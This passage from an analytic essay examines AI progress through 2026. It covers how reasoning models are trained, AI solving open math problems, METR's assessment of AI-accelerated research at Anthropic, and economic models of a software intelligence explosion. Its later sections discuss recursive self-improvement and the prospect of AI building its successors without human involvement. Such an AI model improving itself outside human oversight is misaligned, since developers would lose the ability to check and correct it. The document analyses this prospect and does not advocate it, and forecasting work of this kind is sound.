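Using figures from its own work, OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such figures contradict the benchmark trends. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

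The choice of success rate may explain much of the disagreement. If we draw a logistic curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month, the length of task that agents complete half the time rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. That is not much slower than on METR's benchmark. The length that they complete 80 percent of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This 80 percent result is a rough guess because it lies well outside the data, but it suggests that agents' reliability on short tasks is improving much more slowly than their ability to do longer ones. A company that needs reliable work would see much less of a speed-up than METR's chart shows.

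### How a reasoning model learns

OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but kept most of its training secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it had trained a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1.

DeepSeek began with a pretrained language model and gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. For each problem the model wrote a group of attempts, each with its working. A program gave an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and added a second reward, with the same weight, for following the required format. Leaving the format aside, training then gave attempt *i* a weight

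Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where rᵢ is its reward. If two attempts out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the words of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these weights. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

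R1-Zero, an experimental version of DeepSeek's R1, learned to reason without being told how or shown human examples of worked solutions. Its attempts grew longer during training because long attempts succeeded more often, and it began to check its work and go back when something looked wrong. Its accuracy on a difficult American school math contest rose from 15.6 to 71 percent over thousands of training steps.

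Writing before answering helps because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A 60-layer model that answers immediately can do at most 60 sequential layers of computation. If it first writes 1,000 tokens, each token can depend on the ones before it, so the model can build on its earlier results a thousand times.

### Whether reasoning models were a breakthrough

Reasoning models plausibly count as a sudden jump on size alone. Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg concluded in 2025 that, on some benchmarks, they were as big an improvement as the transformer. OpenAI's pretraining figures strengthen the case, since GPT-5.2 predicted text about as well as GPT-4 but was far more capable. More compute and data do not seem to have been enough to produce this gain without the training that came after pretraining.

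But the ideas were several years old by then. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a model that OpenAI trained on grade-school math problems in 2021. It scored 55 percent, while a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60 percent. The same year, Nye and colleagues at Google showed that models calculate better when they write down intermediate steps. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own written solutions, using those that had led to right answers, which is most of the method for making a reasoning model. Their model matched one 30 times its size on a test of common sense.

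About two and a half years passed between that paper and o1. Some of the delay probably came from engineering, but weak pretrained models were a problem too. DeepSeek tried its reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth the size of the one behind R1, and the model scored 47 percent on the same contest. The small model scored 73 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it on solutions written by R1. It could use good reasoning after seeing examples, but was much worse at discovering it.

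OpenAI's own research also points to pretraining. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A model that is better at this needs fewer written steps and has fewer chances to make a mistake, so part of the progress that seems to come from the new method comes from pretraining.

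The history resembles AlexNet's, in which a known idea became valuable once other inputs had improved enough. An observer in 2022 could have read about the idea but would have had trouble guessing when it would become useful.

Reasoning models also came with their own small hardware overhang. Suppose a laboratory uses 1 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Increasing its reinforcement learning compute tenfold would raise its total compute by only 9 percent. Another tenfold increase would make the two amounts equal and roughly double the original total. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the laboratory's total compute. OpenAI took advantage of this overhang with GPT-5. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

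If the 2024 speed-up came mainly from this catching up, it should have faded by now. It has not visibly faded, but OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster in early 2026, which could have hidden a slowdown in the gains from reinforcement learning.

### Mathematics as a test case

Over the past year, AI has advanced most abruptly in mathematics. Leading models struggled with arithmetic in 2023 and nearly matched the best school contestants in 2025 (Understanding AI, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI announced ten more major results on 1 August. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of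 fluid flow, in 88 hours in September.

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 problems at once. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and a solution took about three hours' worth of compute on average. Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that, by one ranking, the 372 included 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

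djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. To turn this into years of earlier progress, one needs an earlier rate, and there are several to choose from.

| Earlier rate | What 32 solutions are worth |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 32 between 1992 and 2025 | More than 34 years |
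| Four in the best single year | 8 years |
| Half of all notable conjectures resolved every 100 years | 56 years |

The last row uses AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which is based on conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. If half of the open conjectures are resolved every 100 years, the share still open after *t* years is 2^(−t/100), which falls to 68 percent after 56 years. AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort its estimate. Still, two of the three rates put the jump well above the group's ten-year mark, and the other assumes that every year could have been as good as the best.

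So there was a large discontinuity on this measure, but AI's mathematical ability may not have jumped, because open problems are an unusual test. Mathematicians have already solved the easier problems, so the ones still open start at about the limit of what people have managed. Suppose AI's ability rises by one point every six months, people have solved everything below ten points, and the 100 most famous open problems are spread evenly between 10 and 13. An AI that starts at zero would solve none of them for five years and then 33 in the next six months, even though its ability rose at a constant rate throughout.

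In this toy example, the next two half-years would yield roughly as many solutions again, and then the supply would run out. A real slowdown would be hard to interpret because the remaining problems might be much harder. Nobody can measure the difficulty of an open problem in advance, so this explanation can easily be fitted to almost any result.

Some evidence still suggests that progress was gradual. Over five years, models passed a series of harder tests, from primary-school arithmetic to university entrance exams to olympiads, before they solved open problems. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that older models could also solve some of the August problems when someone tried them, so part of the wave was a backlog. Several developers also reached this stage at about the same time. Anthropic's Claude found a counterexample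 to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions in July, and Google followed in the autumn. If a single secret idea had been responsible, one company would more likely have pulled far ahead of the others.

However, steady improvement is unlikely to be the full explanation. OpenAI's run of important results began after it upgraded to a model from its recent period of rapid improvement in pretraining. Ability probably rose faster than usual just as it reached the threshold, and counting solved problems can't separate the effect of faster improvement from that of crossing the threshold.

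djbinder also tested a less flattering explanation, that AI mostly solves problems by finding counterexamples, which might need more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. OpenAI's success rate is harder to interpret. The 372 problems are about 9 percent of those it tried, but the company has not released data on which ones the model failed to solve, so outsiders cannot see where its limits are.

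### A record without a new idea

By contrast, the search for elliptic curves of high rank sped up in 2026. Elliptic curves are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all of its infinite families of fractional solutions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, but he and Zev Klagsbrun did not reach 29 until 2024. According to Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation*, AI-assisted searches reached 30 and 31 in August 2026 and had reached 32 by mid-November.

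At the earlier pace of one step in 18 years, three steps would have taken 54 years. This speedup is about as large as the jump in solved problems, although a single interval is a poor baseline. Yet all the new curves come from a technique that Elkies invented in 2006. Samuel Li, an engineer who takes part in the search, estimates that he and others have searched about 10^19 curves. They have found three of rank at least 32. Li has found more surfaces that work like the one Elkies used, but nobody has found a different kind of method.

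Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the record curves, told Quanta that he had half expected a new record every week, as if someone had an unpublished method for producing ever higher ranks. The records did not come that fast. Whether ranks have an upper limit is still unknown, and Combes's collaborator Blair Butler thinks that answering this will take a new idea, which neither people nor machines seem to have. Easier search can therefore produce a sudden jump in a measure, equal to decades of earlier progress, with little progress on the underlying question.

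### Progress inside Anthropic

Released models do not show how fast laboratories are improving their unreleased ones. From August to October 2026, METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 of its employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

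The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of ECI. Its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this result depends on including unreleased models. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

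METR's estimate does not just reflect the 2024 speed-up, because the earlier period already included Anthropic's first reasoning models. But METR lists several reasons why its estimate may be too high, including signs that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. Multiplying METR's factor of two by Epoch AI's factor of two to three would therefore count some of the same progress twice.

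METR thinks AI's help with research now accounts for most of the acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If AI accounts for just over half of the additional speed, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.4 times as fast as before without AI's help. People still mostly direct the research and use AI as an assistant.

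Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported a much larger effect, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both figures can be right, because if 55 percent of the work becomes 12 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes half the time. Self-reports are also unreliable, and METR found them hard to interpret.

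METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. It also warns that Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, as Epoch AI's measures do. The acceleration could be smaller or absent in work that depends on judgment.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. As a result, the public cannot tell whether the speed-up comes from one new idea or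 hundreds of small improvements.

The wording of such claims can depend on who has seen the data. Earlier, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

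## How fast a breakthrough could turn into a takeoff

A twofold speed-up like the one METR found at Anthropic would fit ten years of progress into five years, not a few months. A single new idea could cause a faster takeoff if developers could apply it immediately to chips they already had, or if the resulting AI could improve its successors faster and faster.

### What an idea is worth on existing hardware

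Davidson's "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, offers a way to size the immediate effect. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of *G* each year, an idea that makes training *g* times as efficient puts a developer ahead of the trend by

years = ln g / ln G

The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods add another factor of 3 a year. Multiplying these gives a *G* of 12.3, so a method that is 100 times as efficient is equivalent to about 1.8 years of progress. This estimate depends heavily on what would have happened without the new method.

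| What keeps growing without the idea | Growth per year | Worth of a 100-fold idea |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, and methods at Epoch AI's higher estimate | 4.1 × 10 = 41 | 1.2 years |
| Training compute, and methods at Ho and colleagues' estimate | 4.1 × 3 = 12.3 | 1.8 years |
| Methods and compute per dollar, with flat budgets | 1.39 × 3 = 4.2 | 3.2 years |
| Compute per dollar alone | 1.39 | 14 years |

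The figure of 1.39 comes from a 2023 Epoch AI estimate that the computation machine-learning chips offer per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. If hardware prices fell faster, for example from $200,000 to $30,000 in five years, the last figure would be 12 years instead of 14.

The last row is a fair comparison only if researchers have stopped finding better methods and companies have stopped raising their budgets. That is roughly the plateau in the original claim, but it does not describe 2026. At the actual rate of progress, even a hundredfold gain, more than the transformer brought at 2017 levels of compute, equals less than two years of progress.

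Two years of progress could still arrive very quickly. Suppose a laboratory's chips perform 10^20 useful operations a second, and its best model took 10^27 operations, or 116 days, to train. With the new method, the laboratory could train an equally good model in 28 hours. If it trained for the full 116 days, it would get a result that would have taken 32 years with the old method on the same chips.

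The laboratory could also use those chips to run many copies of the model. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second is probably enough to match a human brain, given the right software. If the new model needed that much computing power, the chips could run 100,000 copies. The formula for years gained leaves out this sudden increase in available labor.

These examples assume that the method works at full scale on the first attempt. Developers usually tune a method in small runs and then scale it up in stages. Four month-long test runs, each ten times larger than the last, would delay the full-scale run by four months.

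### Whether compute is still getting cheaper

Cheaper chips account for only a small part of the growth in training compute. Over five years, the computation a dollar buys grows 5.2-fold at a rate of 1.39-fold a year, while training compute grows about 1,160-fold at 4.1-fold a year. The remaining factor of roughly 220 has to come from bigger budgets, longer runs and better use of the chips. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

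A laboratory can't count on finding cheap spare capacity, because some hardware prices have recently risen. In January 2026 Amazon raised the hourly price of a reserved machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips by about 15 percent, from $34.61 to $39.80. That month, the market research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory chips to rise by 55 to 60 percent in one quarter. Higher rents for existing chips don't mean that hardware has stopped improving, since newer chips may still do more work per dollar.

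Chip rents may keep rising because of progress in AI. Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarises Dwarkesh Patel's argument that developers with better models can earn more from the same chip, and so can pay more to rent it. If one chip could do the work of a software engineer who earns $200,000 a year, a company could pay up to about $23 an hour to run it day and night. Amazon's new price is about $5 an hour per chip.

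Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how the earlier surplus arose. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making AI chips. According to Second Thoughts, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year. At Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold a year, the total increase would be only about 170-fold, but capacity would still have grown far faster than prices fell.

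AI companies now use much of that capacity themselves. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. A laboratory with a breakthrough could move chips to a training run from serving customers and from other research. If its largest run normally used a tenth of its chips, it could make the run ten times larger. This would equal about 1.6 years of growth in training compute, but the laboratory could do it only once. After that, it would have to outbid other companies or wait for new data centres.

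A newcomer would find much more idle hardware if the AI boom had already ended. If language models stopped improving and customers lost interest, companies would have a huge number of chips and little use for them, and whoever found a better method could rent them cheaply. A plateau could therefore create a large hardware overhang, but the overhang would start to shrink after a few years even if the plateau continued, because chips wear out and companies would buy few new ones.

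Byrnes's scenario avoids these limits because it needs only about ten data-centre chips. If he is right about that, thousands of groups already have enough hardware, and neither prices nor shortages would slow a takeoff much.

### When AI improves its own software

Unlike an overhang, which provides a one-time gain, a feedback loop could keep producing gains. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up its own progress so much that years of advances take months or less. The paper focuses on explosions driven by software alone, which would not have to wait for new chips, and argues that preliminary evidence suggests they are possible.

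Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the model that researchers commonly use for this. It adapts an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as software improves.

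Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute *C*. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C · A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c combines the constants. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the additional researchers more than make up for the ideas getting harder. It slows down if β is larger. The table starts each case with a doubling that takes 12 months.

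| Doubling | λ − β = 0.5 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |

If λ − β is 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency takes 71 percent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. If λ − β is −0.5, software still becomes 26 times as efficient in ten years, compared with about 1,000 times if its efficiency kept doubling every year.

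Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real software to become infinitely efficient. The model is useful if it describes much of the rise before some limit takes over. One limit is the generation time, which is how long AI takes to design, train and test a successor. In the accelerating case above, software would be 256 times as efficient as at the start after eight doublings, and the ninth would take only about three weeks. If a generation takes at least a month, growth has to fall behind the curve at around that point. Growth could stay extremely fast, because each generation might bring a larger improvement than the last, but efficiency could no longer reach infinity by a fixed date.

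The choice of equation also affects the forecast. Under Jones's formula, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this isn't true in general. If dA/dt equals *A* times its natural logarithm, growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. A system that starts at 10 gets to about 520 after one unit of time and 24 million after two. People living through such a takeoff would hardly care about the difference, but a forecaster who fits Jones's formula to early data would wrongly predict that *A* reaches infinity on a particular date.

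The model also assumes that progress adds more copies of the researchers but doesn't make them smarter. Ord therefore considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could work on its own intelligence as well as its efficiency.

A breakthrough would affect the loop as well as the hardware. Suppose λ − β is 0.5 and a new idea makes software 100 times as efficient. The growth rate rises tenfold, and a doubling that used to take 12 months takes about five weeks. If λ − β is −0.5, the same idea cuts the growth rate to a tenth. That seems wrong for a breakthrough, because the equation assumes every gain uses up easy ideas, while a new architecture might bring new ones. Estimates of β from ordinary research are therefore a poor guide to what would follow the kind of discovery Byrnes expects, and could be too high or too low.

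### How strong the feedback is

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate their ratio. If research input grows at a steady rate, Jones's equation implies that software eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. One can therefore calculate

r = λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

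An *r* above 1 means that λ is larger than β, so the loop accelerates.

The result depends on what counts as research input. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* discusses estimates for AI laboratories in which research labour grows about 2.3-fold a year and software efficiency about 3-fold, which are continuous growth rates of 0.85 and 1.1. If labour were the only input, *r* would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, which is high enough for a software intelligence explosion.

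But the compute that laboratories use for experiments has also grown, at a rate of 1.3. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third, total input grows at about 1.15, and *r* falls to 0.96. During an explosion on fixed hardware, only labour would grow, so better software would increase only a third of the input and the effective *r* would fall to about 0.32. On these assumptions, *r* would have to be about three times as high for the loop to sustain itself.

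Naam (2026) concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to cause an explosion. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also modeled the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That alone would not prevent an explosion. A positive β means ideas are getting harder to find, but growth slows only if β is larger than λ.

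These estimates are too imprecise to settle the question. In a research note, METR (2026), two METR researchers who wrote a paper on the same question with seven economists call their choice of parameters very loose. The greatest uncertainty is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better methods. The researchers list several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, compute for training or running models, and experiments. Improvements might also be limited to research skills. They did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

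### Whether experiments need more compute

The drop from 1.3 to 0.32 comes entirely from treating compute as a separate input, so much of the dispute is about how well researchers can make up for a lack of it. Economists often describe this with the formula

F = [a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where *F* is the effective research input, *K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is labour and *a* sets their relative importance. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table keeps compute fixed, gives both inputs equal importance, and shows how much research input grows when labour does.

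| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.0-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 10,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 100-fold | 2,550-fold |

When σ is below 1, compute limits the research input, however many researchers are added. At σ = 0.5, unlimited labour only doubles the research input. When σ is above 1, labour can replace compute without limit.

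Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first version, which used total research compute, labour could easily replace compute. The second version took into account that experiments at the size of the best current models have become much more expensive. In that version, the laboratories needed both inputs together, and a shortage of compute would stop an explosion.

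The disagreement is therefore partly about how large an experiment must be to give reliable results. A fixed stock of chips allows many tests on small models but very few near full scale. The transformer's history gives some support to the view that tests must be large, because its advantage over the LSTM was several times larger at high compute than at low compute. But researchers could see that advantage grow across fairly small runs, and could have used the trend to predict its size at larger scales.

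In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson argues that compute and labour replace each other more easily in AI research than in the industries economists usually study. For example, better researchers can choose more informative experiments and stop bad ones early. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a tenfold gain lets the same chips train ten times as many models of a given ability. Davidson thinks there is a good chance that compute won't slow an explosion until its late stages.

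A very low σ also fits badly with the past. Since AlexNet, compute for experiments has grown by a factor of roughly 100 million, while labour in leading AI research has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were in balance in 2012, labour is the scarce input now, and adding many more AI researchers would help enormously. If they are in balance today, compute must have been so scarce in 2012 that additional researchers were almost useless. Neither case fits the idea that compute has always been the main limit.

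Researchers may also duplicate more of one another's work as their number grows, however much compute they have. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments with groups of AI agents and finds that larger groups finish more problems sooner but can't solve much harder ones. In Jones's equation, this means a low λ. Running 100 times as many agents speeds up research tenfold if λ is 0.5, but only 1.6-fold if λ is 0.1. These results may understate λ in practice, because most of them come from testing how well agents cooperate on one hard problem, whereas a laboratory can divide much of its research into separate experiments.

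Faster researchers avoid some of this duplication, since each can build on their own earlier results. Dwarkesh Patel expects an automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person. He assumes that AI works about ten times as fast, and it can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a person normally works. This advantage would largely disappear when the next step depends on a training run. If a person thinks for one day and then waits four days for a result, thinking 50 times as fast shortens the cycle only from five days to just over four.

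### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains grew with compute. An explosion on fixed hardware would lack the part of those gains that came from larger training runs, so estimates of *r* based on past progress are too high.

Forethought estimates that the correction could be large. Gundlach and colleagues' original figures imply that methods improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. Had compute stayed at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, with a doubling about every 13 months. This would reduce an *r* of 1.3 to about 0.7, turning an apparent explosion into a slowdown. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, so progress would look even slower in years without a comparable discovery.

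Davidson thinks the necessary correction is probably much smaller, because he guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. He gives the example of a hypothetical company that trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. If its old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, it records a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of the larger run, it should train a smaller model with the new methods and only 10^25 operations. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

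In terms of growth rates, the correction lowers the numerator of *r* by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.3 would fall to roughly 1, so close to the threshold that the true value could be on either side. Companies could settle this part of the dispute by publishing such comparisons. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold annual efficiency gains, and suspects that these figures were calculated with the uncorrected method.

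The same finding can also support the case for an explosion. If larger training runs make new kinds of improvement possible, past returns may be a poor guide to returns at unexplored scales. Forethought gives the example of developers using 10^32 operations for a training run, after which AI takes over the research. Many powerful methods might work at that scale that were useless at 10^27. People who expect a breakthrough could argue that such methods already exist at today's scale, and that researchers haven't had time to look for them.

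If software gains depend on compute growing while researchers work, software can't get far ahead of hardware, and a takeoff will last at least as long as it takes to build data centres. If a large increase in compute has already made many undiscovered methods workable, AI researchers could find and use them quickly without any new chips. The available evidence comes from periods when compute was growing, so it doesn't show how many undiscovered methods remain at a fixed amount of compute.

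### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

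His main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. AI is good at long, well-defined problems that require persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and he thinks AI research consists largely of such problems. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the understanding it brings, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient. Patel adds that the researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas that were already known. AI that tried many such combinations might find the next breakthrough sooner.

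Critics replied that developers have to decide what to measure before AI can improve it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist, such as prediction loss on unseen text and how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He found that better training data was the largest source of pretraining progress, and argues that it comes mainly from improved filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers, he says, can do this work without being experts in the subject. This is a good answer for pretraining, but it is weaker for the ability to choose useful research questions, since METR's staff found that none of the tests designed by models were useful.

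Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil agrees that AI will make research more productive, but sees too little evidence that this feedback loop could continue through many factors of ten with fixed compute and data. If the loop ended sooner, there would be a burst of progress that then faded.

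In the same conversation, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance of the explosion above 50 percent. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that the weaknesses of current models, such as their need for huge amounts of data, will disappear fairly quickly after that. On this view, AI itself would find the more efficient learner that Byrnes expects people to find. Clark, in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), gives at least a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, considers fully automated research in 2027 a real possibility but less likely than not, and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the default.

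In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said that it had met the threshold. The threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration, and Anthropic said it based its decision on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The statement is therefore a forecast by people with access to private data, and does not show that a self-sustaining loop has begun.

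Some critics think Anthropic's progress depends more on money than on feedback. Hyperdimensional mentions the objection that the company's spending on compute is growing faster than its models' abilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but a lab also needs compute to run experiments and AI researchers. If this other compute caused the speed-up, it would continue only as long as the company could keep buying chips, and a takeoff on fixed hardware would be less likely than the headline figure suggests.

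Even a successful software loop might take years to transform the physical economy. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes a scenario in which AI begins to improve itself between 2028 and 2032 but remains slow to learn new skills. Robots become generally useful two or three years later, and industry then needs another three to five years to convert to building them. Automated industry would not match the human economy's capacity to build more compute until sometime between 2034 and 2039. The forecast depends on AI remaining a slow learner, which is the limitation that a new learning algorithm, or a fast enough software loop, would be most likely to remove.
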